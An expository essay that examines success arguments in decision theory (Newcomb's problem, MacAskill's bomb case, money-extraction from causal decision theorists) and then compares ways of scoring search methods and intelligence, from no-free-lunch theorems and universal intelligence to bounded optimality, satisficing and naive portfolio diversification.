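No decision theory can win on every problem. If a tyrant burns followers of functional decision theory at the stake, for example, they will do worse than everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim superiority for the theory only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* similarly requires that the outcome not depend on how someone reaches a choice. In Newcomb's version, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin, so Arbital suggests a predictor who can foresee the toss.

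Excluding the tyrant is reasonable, but Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what "depends on" means in the fairness condition. If an outcome depends on behaviour whenever the behaviour is evidence of it, evidential theory will often do best. If the dependence has to be causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser can't affect. On a third reading, functional theory does best in many of the fair problems, but Schwarz thinks this reading is tailored to the theory. His objection seems right, because the fairness condition was supposed to identify neutral problems, and one has to settle the main dispute before applying it.

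To find out how well she would have done by two-boxing, a follower of functional decision theory has to suppose that a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like supposing that 34 + 42 isn't 76. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so from the supposition that the function recommends two-boxing, one could derive both that the box would be empty and that it would be full. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the theory has no general account of how its followers would have done if they had chosen differently, which the claim that they do better depends on.

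### Acts, policies and algorithms

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which functional decision theory implies that someone should take a box she can see contains a bomb. She must choose between two open boxes, and she knows the outcome of each choice. If she takes the left box, the bomb in it will burn her to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because he expected her to take the right one, and he left a note saying so. He is long dead, and she is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever again respond to what kind of person she is.

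MacAskill concludes that the theory violates a minimal requirement, that someone who knows exactly what each option would give her should choose the best one. Abram Demski replied that the case looks different if we judge her whole policy, rather than this one act, by the probabilities that held before the prediction. Someone whose policy is to take the left box whatever the note says almost always finds no bomb and saves $100, and she burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases. Unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to her, the policy does better on average than paying. Demski adds that anyone who sets a decision problem should also say how people come to face it, and with what probability, because we should use those probabilities to judge their policies.

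MacAskill objected that earlier probabilities are a strange basis for a choice. If a man expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that he prefers hummus, he should clearly order hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by the earlier probabilities was "taste both and order the one you like", which also leads to hummus. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb case, where the best policy and the best act do differ.

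Schwarz gives an example that separates policies from algorithms. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional theory to make it. If the theory ruled out having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would then not exist. The man prefers a miserable existence to not existing, so under functional theory he should have children.

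| What we rank | Transparent boxes, with the million in view | The bomb | Having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, given what the chooser now knows | Take both | Pay the $100 | Don't |
| The chooser's own policy, judged from before any prediction | Take one | Take the left box | Don't |
| The algorithm, wherever anyone runs it | Take one | Take the left box | Do |

The advice in each row is best by that row's own comparison. In the last column, people who follow functional theory live worse lives than people who don't. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that followers of the theory are also more likely to have been born, so whether they do better depends on whether we count people who never existed.

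MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper puts several of these comparisons under the single heading of utility achieved. They write, for example, that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional theory. MacAskill replies that which theory would serve her best depends on the world she lives in. The most useful method for her probably wouldn't be any of the three theories, since no one can do the calculations all day. He compares this with chess, in which checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win needs rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. On his view, a person can be right to become someone who pays drivers, even though paying, once safe, is still the wrong act. Parfit said much the same about the father and the drug.

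Success may also depend on what people want rather than which theory they follow. Schwarz notes that a very vengeful person will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if she follows causal theory, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Similarly, a hitchhiker who hates breaking promises would pay the driver, and so would get his lift.

### Turning the question on evidential theory

Wells thinks a success argument can be sound if everyone has the same opportunities. His test case begins with a box that contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, depending on a fair coin. A player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. On average, people who take it for free make $1,000 a round and people who pay lose $2,000.

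A predictor now forecasts whether the player will pay, then sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin. The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee not to look. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. The evidential values after looking are as follows.

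| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 (certainly the cheque) | $2,667 (cheque with probability 2/3) |
| Light off | −$3,667 (cheque with probability 1/3) | −$4,000 (certainly the bill) |

An evidential theorist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She knows this beforehand, and knows that paying for the box loses $2,000 on average. So she pays the fee not to look and then takes the box for free, averaging $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free in either case and makes $1,000. The coin toss gave both of them the same boxes, so the evidential theorist can't use the two-boxers' excuse.

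Arif Ahmed, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which this happens. He finds four possible problems in the example and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. Weatherson takes the central point to be that the two players know different things about what they will do later, so they aren't in the same position when they decide about the fee. He replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If such a difference makes the comparison unfair, it also makes the original taunt unfair. This reply seems correct, though it doesn't show that either argument works.

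Someone might also object that the evidential theorist does worse only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the causal theorist can't bind herself either and still does better.

Weatherson's own example avoids the dispute about later choices. A player sees how a fair coin lands and then says "up" or "down". A demon hears what the player says and guesses how the coin landed. The demon hasn't seen the coin but has reliably predicted the player's strategy. These are the player's winnings.

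| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidential theorist reasons that if she says "up", the demon has probably predicted that she always does. He then learns nothing from her word, so he guesses at random, which is worth 34 to her. If she says "down", he has probably predicted that and will guess tails, which is worth 44. So she says "down". But her strategy also lets him work out when the coin has landed heads, and she averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42.

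There are now many causal theories, which agree about Newcomb's problem but not about cases like this one. Gallow's version recommends "up" after tails. The demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so an agent who follows Gallow's version averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

Weatherson doesn't take this as a victory for causal theory. If the prize of 400 were 50, Gallow's follower would average 39.5 and the evidential theorist would still average 42. Yet neither theory's advice would change, because that prize is available only after heads, when both advise "up" anyway. The averages therefore depend on the size of a prize that neither player had reason to consider at the only point where their choices differ. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently use success arguments, and suspects that the same applies to any theory that judges each choice by what can still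 happen.

### A causal theorist who pays to lose

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case in which causal decision theorists give away money they could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he buys has a 0.25 probability of containing the money, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. Under evidential decision theory, he should buy neither box.

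According to causal theory, he should buy a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box has money in it with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. By the causal calculation, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. As soon as he has paid, he realises that the box he chose is probably empty.

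The seller can make money even if her predictions are right only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal calculation still gives the buyer an expected profit of at least 5 cents, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. The buyer can avoid this loss by tossing a coin whose result she can't predict, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who empties the boxes if she sees him do this. They point out that people are bad at being unpredictable. By October 2020, a rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds online and won 61% more often than it lost.

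A causal theorist can still dispute the verdict, because when the buyer chose, one of the boxes looked worth more than its price, given what he could and couldn't affect. The figure of −$0.25 uses probabilities that depend on the buyer's choice, and the causal theorist rejects such probabilities in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the meaning of "expected" is in dispute, so they add a stage that makes the loss certain.

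On Sunday the seller makes her prediction. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as an outside observer would, to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

### What the theories agree on

Some comparisons of success are undisputed. Without the predictor and the light, all three theories advise taking Wells's box for free, and everyone agrees that a person who pays for it does worse because of how she chooses. In such cases, success is a good test of a gambler's method or a rule of thumb, but it can't decide between the theories because they give the same advice.

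Causal and evidential theorists also agree about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined anyone. At that point, becoming a one-boxer would cause the million to be in the opaque box, so even a causal theorist would pay up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to become one. An evidential theorist would pay the same amount not to see inside the opaque box before choosing, because she knows she would take both boxes if she saw. Someone designing an agent for a world full of predictors can use these figures to decide which disposition is worth giving it, whichever theory she accepts, but a causal theorist will still say that taking one box is a mistake when the time comes.

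A more promising test is whether a theory ever leads its followers to a result that is worse, by the theory's own standard, than that of another course they could have taken. By evidential theory's calculation at the start of Wells's game, looking and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000, yet its follower ends up with −$1,000 on average. By causal theory's calculation on Monday, refusing both offers costs nothing, yet its follower pays $0.20. We can see that money is wasted in both cases without choosing between the theories.

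The test isn't completely neutral, because it assumes that a plan is available to someone who knows she won't carry it out. If she has to treat her own later choice as a fact about the world, paying the fee or the 20 cents is the best she can do. Still, it is odd that people who follow a theory of rational choice have to pay to protect themselves from their own rational choices.

The natural repair is to choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal theory that works this way. An agent who follows it refuses the Monday offer but still buys a box when there is only one stage. However, what the theory recommends depends on when the plan begins. Suppose somebody decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces the boxes on Saturday. If her plan begins with Thursday's trivial decision, it comes before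 the scan and she should take one box, but if it begins on Saturday, she should take both. An agent whose plan always begins before the prediction would also take the box with the bomb.

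## Scoring methods across environments and costs

How well a decision theory performs depends on which predictors its followers meet, and a search method's performance likewise depends on its environment. A general score must therefore combine a method's results across many environments, with a weight for each. Under the simplest weighting, which counts every possible problem equally, all search methods get the same score.

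### Why every order of opening boxes does equally well

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for searches through a finite set of candidates. Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a player wants to find a 1 in as few tries as possible. Whichever box she opens first, it holds a 1 in four of the eight possible fillings. Whichever box she opens second holds a 1 in two of the remaining four, so she finds a 1 within two tries in six fillings. Within three tries she finds one in seven, since the eighth filling has no 1. Letting her second choice depend on what she saw in the first box doesn't help, because over all eight fillings the contents of one box carry no information about the others.

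An order of opening can still do well on some fillings, at the expense of the rest.

| Fillings in which the first try finds a 1 | 000, 100, 110, 111 | 001, 010, 011, 101 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening from the left | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Opening from the right | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

According to the general theorem, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible functions. This holds for any number of tries and any way of scoring the values found. A method that climbs towards higher values therefore finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than a method that heads downhill.

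This average gives every function the same weight, and most functions have no pattern, but real problems usually do. For example, the temperature at one point on a road is a good guide to the temperature a metre further on. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that the methods tie exactly when any two functions that contain the same values in a different order are equally probable. With three boxes, 100, 010 and 001 must be equally likely, and so must 110, 101 and 011, while 000 and 111 can have any probability.

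If the problems in a set are all equally likely and no others occur, the set must contain every rearrangement of each of its members. Only 15 of the 255 possible sets of fillings meet this condition, and with eight boxes only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ do. A limit on steepness is enough to break the condition. For example, if neighbouring heights on a path never differ by more than a metre, the path can have heights of 0, 1 and 2 metres in that order, but not 0, 2 and 1.

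Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the methods also tie if we average over all possible probability distributions instead of all functions. Knowing that problems have some structure doesn't justify a choice of method unless we know which structure it is.

In one of Wolpert's examples, two scientists have the same set of prediction methods. One tests them on data she has held back and uses the method that did best. The other uses the method that did worst. On average over all possible problems, the second scientist predicts new cases as well as the first. Nobody would choose a method the second way, and Wolpert infers that everyone relies on an assumption about which problems are likely, though it is very hard to state mathematically. The theorem shows that a claim that any method is generally superior includes a claim about the world,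 but it gives us no reason to think the two scientists are equally good in practice.

### Does a successful search need information beforehand?

William Dembski and Robert Marks draw a much stronger conclusion from similar arithmetic. If a blind search finds a target with probability p and another search finds it with probability q, they say the second search has log₂(q/p) bits of "active information". For example, if a blind search succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and a better method succeeds half the time, the better method has log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

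In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) argue that someone must first find the better method, and that this gets exponentially harder as the method's active information increases. Averaging shows why one might think so. Suppose that the available methods succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. At most one method in 512 can then succeed half the time, since any more would raise the average. The chance of picking such a method at random is therefore at most 1 in 512, which is equivalent to at least 9 bits, and the method's active information is also 9 bits. Dembski works at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and he and Marks have used such results to argue that Darwinian evolution can't create biological information.

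The critics mostly accept the arithmetic but deny that it describes evolution. In 2007 the mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that if all assignments of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as bad, on average, as replacing its whole genome with a random one. In fact, many such changes do little harm, so similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Häggström also insisted that a uniform distribution is a modelling assumption, not a neutral way to express ignorance.

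Joe Felsenstein and Tom English added in 2015 that most of the "searches" in the average don't resemble organisms. A population whose fitter members leave more offspring already does better than a blind search on most smooth landscapes. Ordinary physics tends to make landscapes smooth, because most things interact weakly with distant things.

A toy model in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), shows what is right in each position. Each creature in an infinite population maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Every day they all receive a new number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. If all possible creatures are equally common at the start, selection never raises the survival rate, and only 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures (5.3%) survives each day.

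But the bias that selection needs can be tiny. Suppose one extra creature in a million follows the rule "return whatever comes". These creatures are still under 1% of the survivors after three days, but about 71% after five, and 73% of the population survives the sixth day. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started with a bias of this kind, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones. Dembski and Marks are therefore right that a search can't beat chance on average without some match between method and problem, but they haven't shown that the match has to come from a designer or another search.

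### Weighting environments by simplicity

If counting all problems equally is hopeless, another option is to give simple problems more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a measure of intelligence on this idea. An agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one. The agent's score is

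Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit in length halves the environment's weight.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in many environments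 but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, since the weights build one view of good reasoning into a test that should compare ways of reasoning.

A function can also be simple to describe but hard to optimise. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that some search methods do better than others under such weights, but that the advantage is limited. For example, "0 everywhere except for a 1 at position 613" is a very short description of a function. Yet if every position is equally likely, finding the 1 among 1,000 boxes takes 500.5 tries on average, whatever order they are opened in. Functions like this keep a fixed share of the weight however many boxes there are, so the expected number of tries must grow in proportion to the number of boxes. The proportion may be tiny, though, so the limit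 is mainly of theoretical interest.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem, because a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 | Reward for agent A | Reward for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.2 | 1 |
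| Third | 10 bits | 3 bits | 0.2 | 1 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.119 and B scores 0.095. On machine 2, A scores 0.032 and B scores 0.157. Neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen on a drastic scale. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the simplicity weights, so it gets the highest possible score on whichever machine supplies those weights. They then constructed a machine around an arbitrary computable policy. If the policy is never to leave the house, for example, the machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent stays indoors but gives no reward ever again once it goes out.

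Suppose this environment has 99% of the weight. An agent that goes out can then expect at most about 0.01, so AIXI stays in if it expects more from doing so. It can't learn better while it stays in, because the two kinds of environment look identical from indoors. This AIXI scores about as badly as the hermit when measured on an ordinary machine, though the hermit scores close to the maximum on the machine Leike and Hutter constructed. The same construction works for any other computable policy, so they conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

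Prediction has less of this problem. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted today, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. The hermit's assumption keeps the hermit from making the observations that would correct it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a test for a natural machine, such as whether programs for imitating other machines are short on it, requires a further machine on which to measure those programs, and that machine has to be chosen too. Ebtekar and colleagues give up on absolute simplicity and instead measure a program's length relative to all the information someone already has. They prove that another predictor can do much better than the resulting one only if it contains extra information about the data. This is a good answer for prediction, but their theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions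 affect what they see.

### What thinking costs

Universal intelligence also does not account for how much computation an agent needs to decide what to do. A lookup table that fills a galaxy scores as high as a small program that behaves identically. Wolpert and Macready count how many candidates a method tests, but not how long it takes to choose them.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in a 2008 essay of that name. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, could only play chess. "Efficient" takes account of the resources used, so it counts against Deep Blue that it examined some 200 million positions a second, vastly more than Kasparov could.

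Measuring efficiency as bits of optimisation divided by resources used favours searches that stop early. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits, but the best of a million draws averages about 0.00002 bits per draw, so a random search scores best if it stops after one draw. It is more sensible to compare methods that have the same resources, or to subtract the value of the resources a search uses from the value of what it finds. Either way, someone must decide how to compare different resources, such as an hour of a grandmaster's thought and an hour of a computer's electricity.

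The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have neither the information nor the computing power to maximise expected utility, and that they often "satisfice" instead, taking the first option that is good enough. For example, suppose someone selling a house gets offers that are equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000. She can't go back to an offer she has refused, and waiting for each one costs her $2,000.

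| Rule | Average number of offers | Average price | Price less costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| Take the first offer of at least $270,000 | 3.3 | $285,000 | $278,300 |
| Take the first offer of at least $280,000 | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| Collect 20 offers and take the best, if buyers will wait | 20 | $295,200 | $255,200 |

The last rule gets the highest price but leaves the seller with much less than either threshold does. The best possible threshold is $280,000, but she could calculate it only if she knew how offers were distributed. Guessing $270,000 costs her just $1,700 on average. With a threshold above $300,000, she would never sell the house, but Simon suggested that people lower their standards when they have trouble finding acceptable options.

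In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a formal standard that accounts for limited computing power. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would achieve higher expected utility in the given environment. Suppose a machine sorts letters that arrive once a second. A quick program takes half a second per letter and sorts 80% of them correctly. A careful program takes two seconds and sorts 98% correctly, but it misses every other letter, so it sorts only 49% of the total correctly and the quick program is better. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program is better because it can process every letter and still sort 98% correctly.

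Bounded optimality avoids a regress. An agent that had to calculate how long to think would also have to decide how long to spend on that calculation, and so on. Instead, the designer chooses a program once and the machine runs it. Finding the best program can be extremely hard, so Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if it would match the best program on hard problems when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

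Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the mental procedure that maximises expected utility minus the cost of the time and effort it takes. Suppose a person is choosing between two options, and each example she calls to mind favours the better one with probability 0.7. She goes with the majority and wins a dollar if she is right. If she values the effort of recalling each example at one cent, she should recall eleven, which makes her right 92% of the time. If she values it at five cents, she should stop after the first, even though she will be wrong 30% of the time, because the gain in accuracy from recalling more would not justify the effort.

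The theory can also become trivial. If a researcher sees someone stop after one example and infers that examples must cost her five cents each, the same method can make almost any amount of thought look optimal. The theory becomes testable when the researcher fixes the cost first and then changes something else. If the prize rises to ten dollars and examples still cost five cents, she should think of fifteen.

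### When the simple rule wins

In resource rationality, a simple rule usually gives up some accuracy to save effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can also be more accurate than complicated ones. On his account of "ecological rationality", a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the environment where people use it. Wolpert similarly holds that a search does well if it suits the problems it is used on.

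In investment, the textbook method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, uses each asset's expected return and how the returns vary together to calculate the split of money that gives the best return for its risk. The split is optimal if those inputs are correct. A simpler rule is to put an equal share of the money into every asset, which requires no data.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They tested the textbook method and 13 refinements of it on seven datasets, and none consistently did better than the equal split. They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. For a set of American stock-market sectors, the textbook method would have achieved a monthly ratio of 0.38 if investors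 had known the figures for the whole period in advance. With estimates from earlier months, it achieved 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the equal split.

The textbook method did badly because of errors in its estimates. For 25 assets, it needs 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, and investors commonly estimate these from five or ten years of monthly data. DeMiguel and his co-authors calculated that the method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

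This result also depends on the environment. DeMiguel and his co-authors point out that most of their assets were themselves portfolios of many stocks, so splitting money equally between them was safer than splitting it between single companies. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that optimisation beats the equal split if investors use plausible long-run estimates instead of the averages of a few recent years. The study shows that the textbook method was "optimal" only on the assumption that its inputs were right, which they weren't in these markets, but it doesn't show that simple rules are better in general.

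### What each score leaves to be chosen

| Score | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Average over all functions | Whether equal weights suit the problems at hand |
| Active information | The target and what counts as a blind search |
| Universal intelligence | The reference machine |
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation | The domains and a common unit for resources |
| Bounded optimality | The machine, the environment and the utilities |
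| Resource rationality | The available procedures and the price of effort |
| Ecological rationality | The environment and what counts as doing well in it |

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. The owner of the letter-sorting machine can settle most of her choices by counting the letters and timing the programs, but there are no comparable facts for choosing the reference machine in a score that covers every computable environment.

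Comparing two methods requires no weights if one does at least as well as the other in every environment, does better in some, and uses no more resources. For example, a search that remembers which boxes it has opened beats an otherwise identical search that sometimes reopens them, if we ignore the extra memory it uses. Among searches that never reopen a box, however, none can beat another in this way across all possible problems, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that their average performance is the same.
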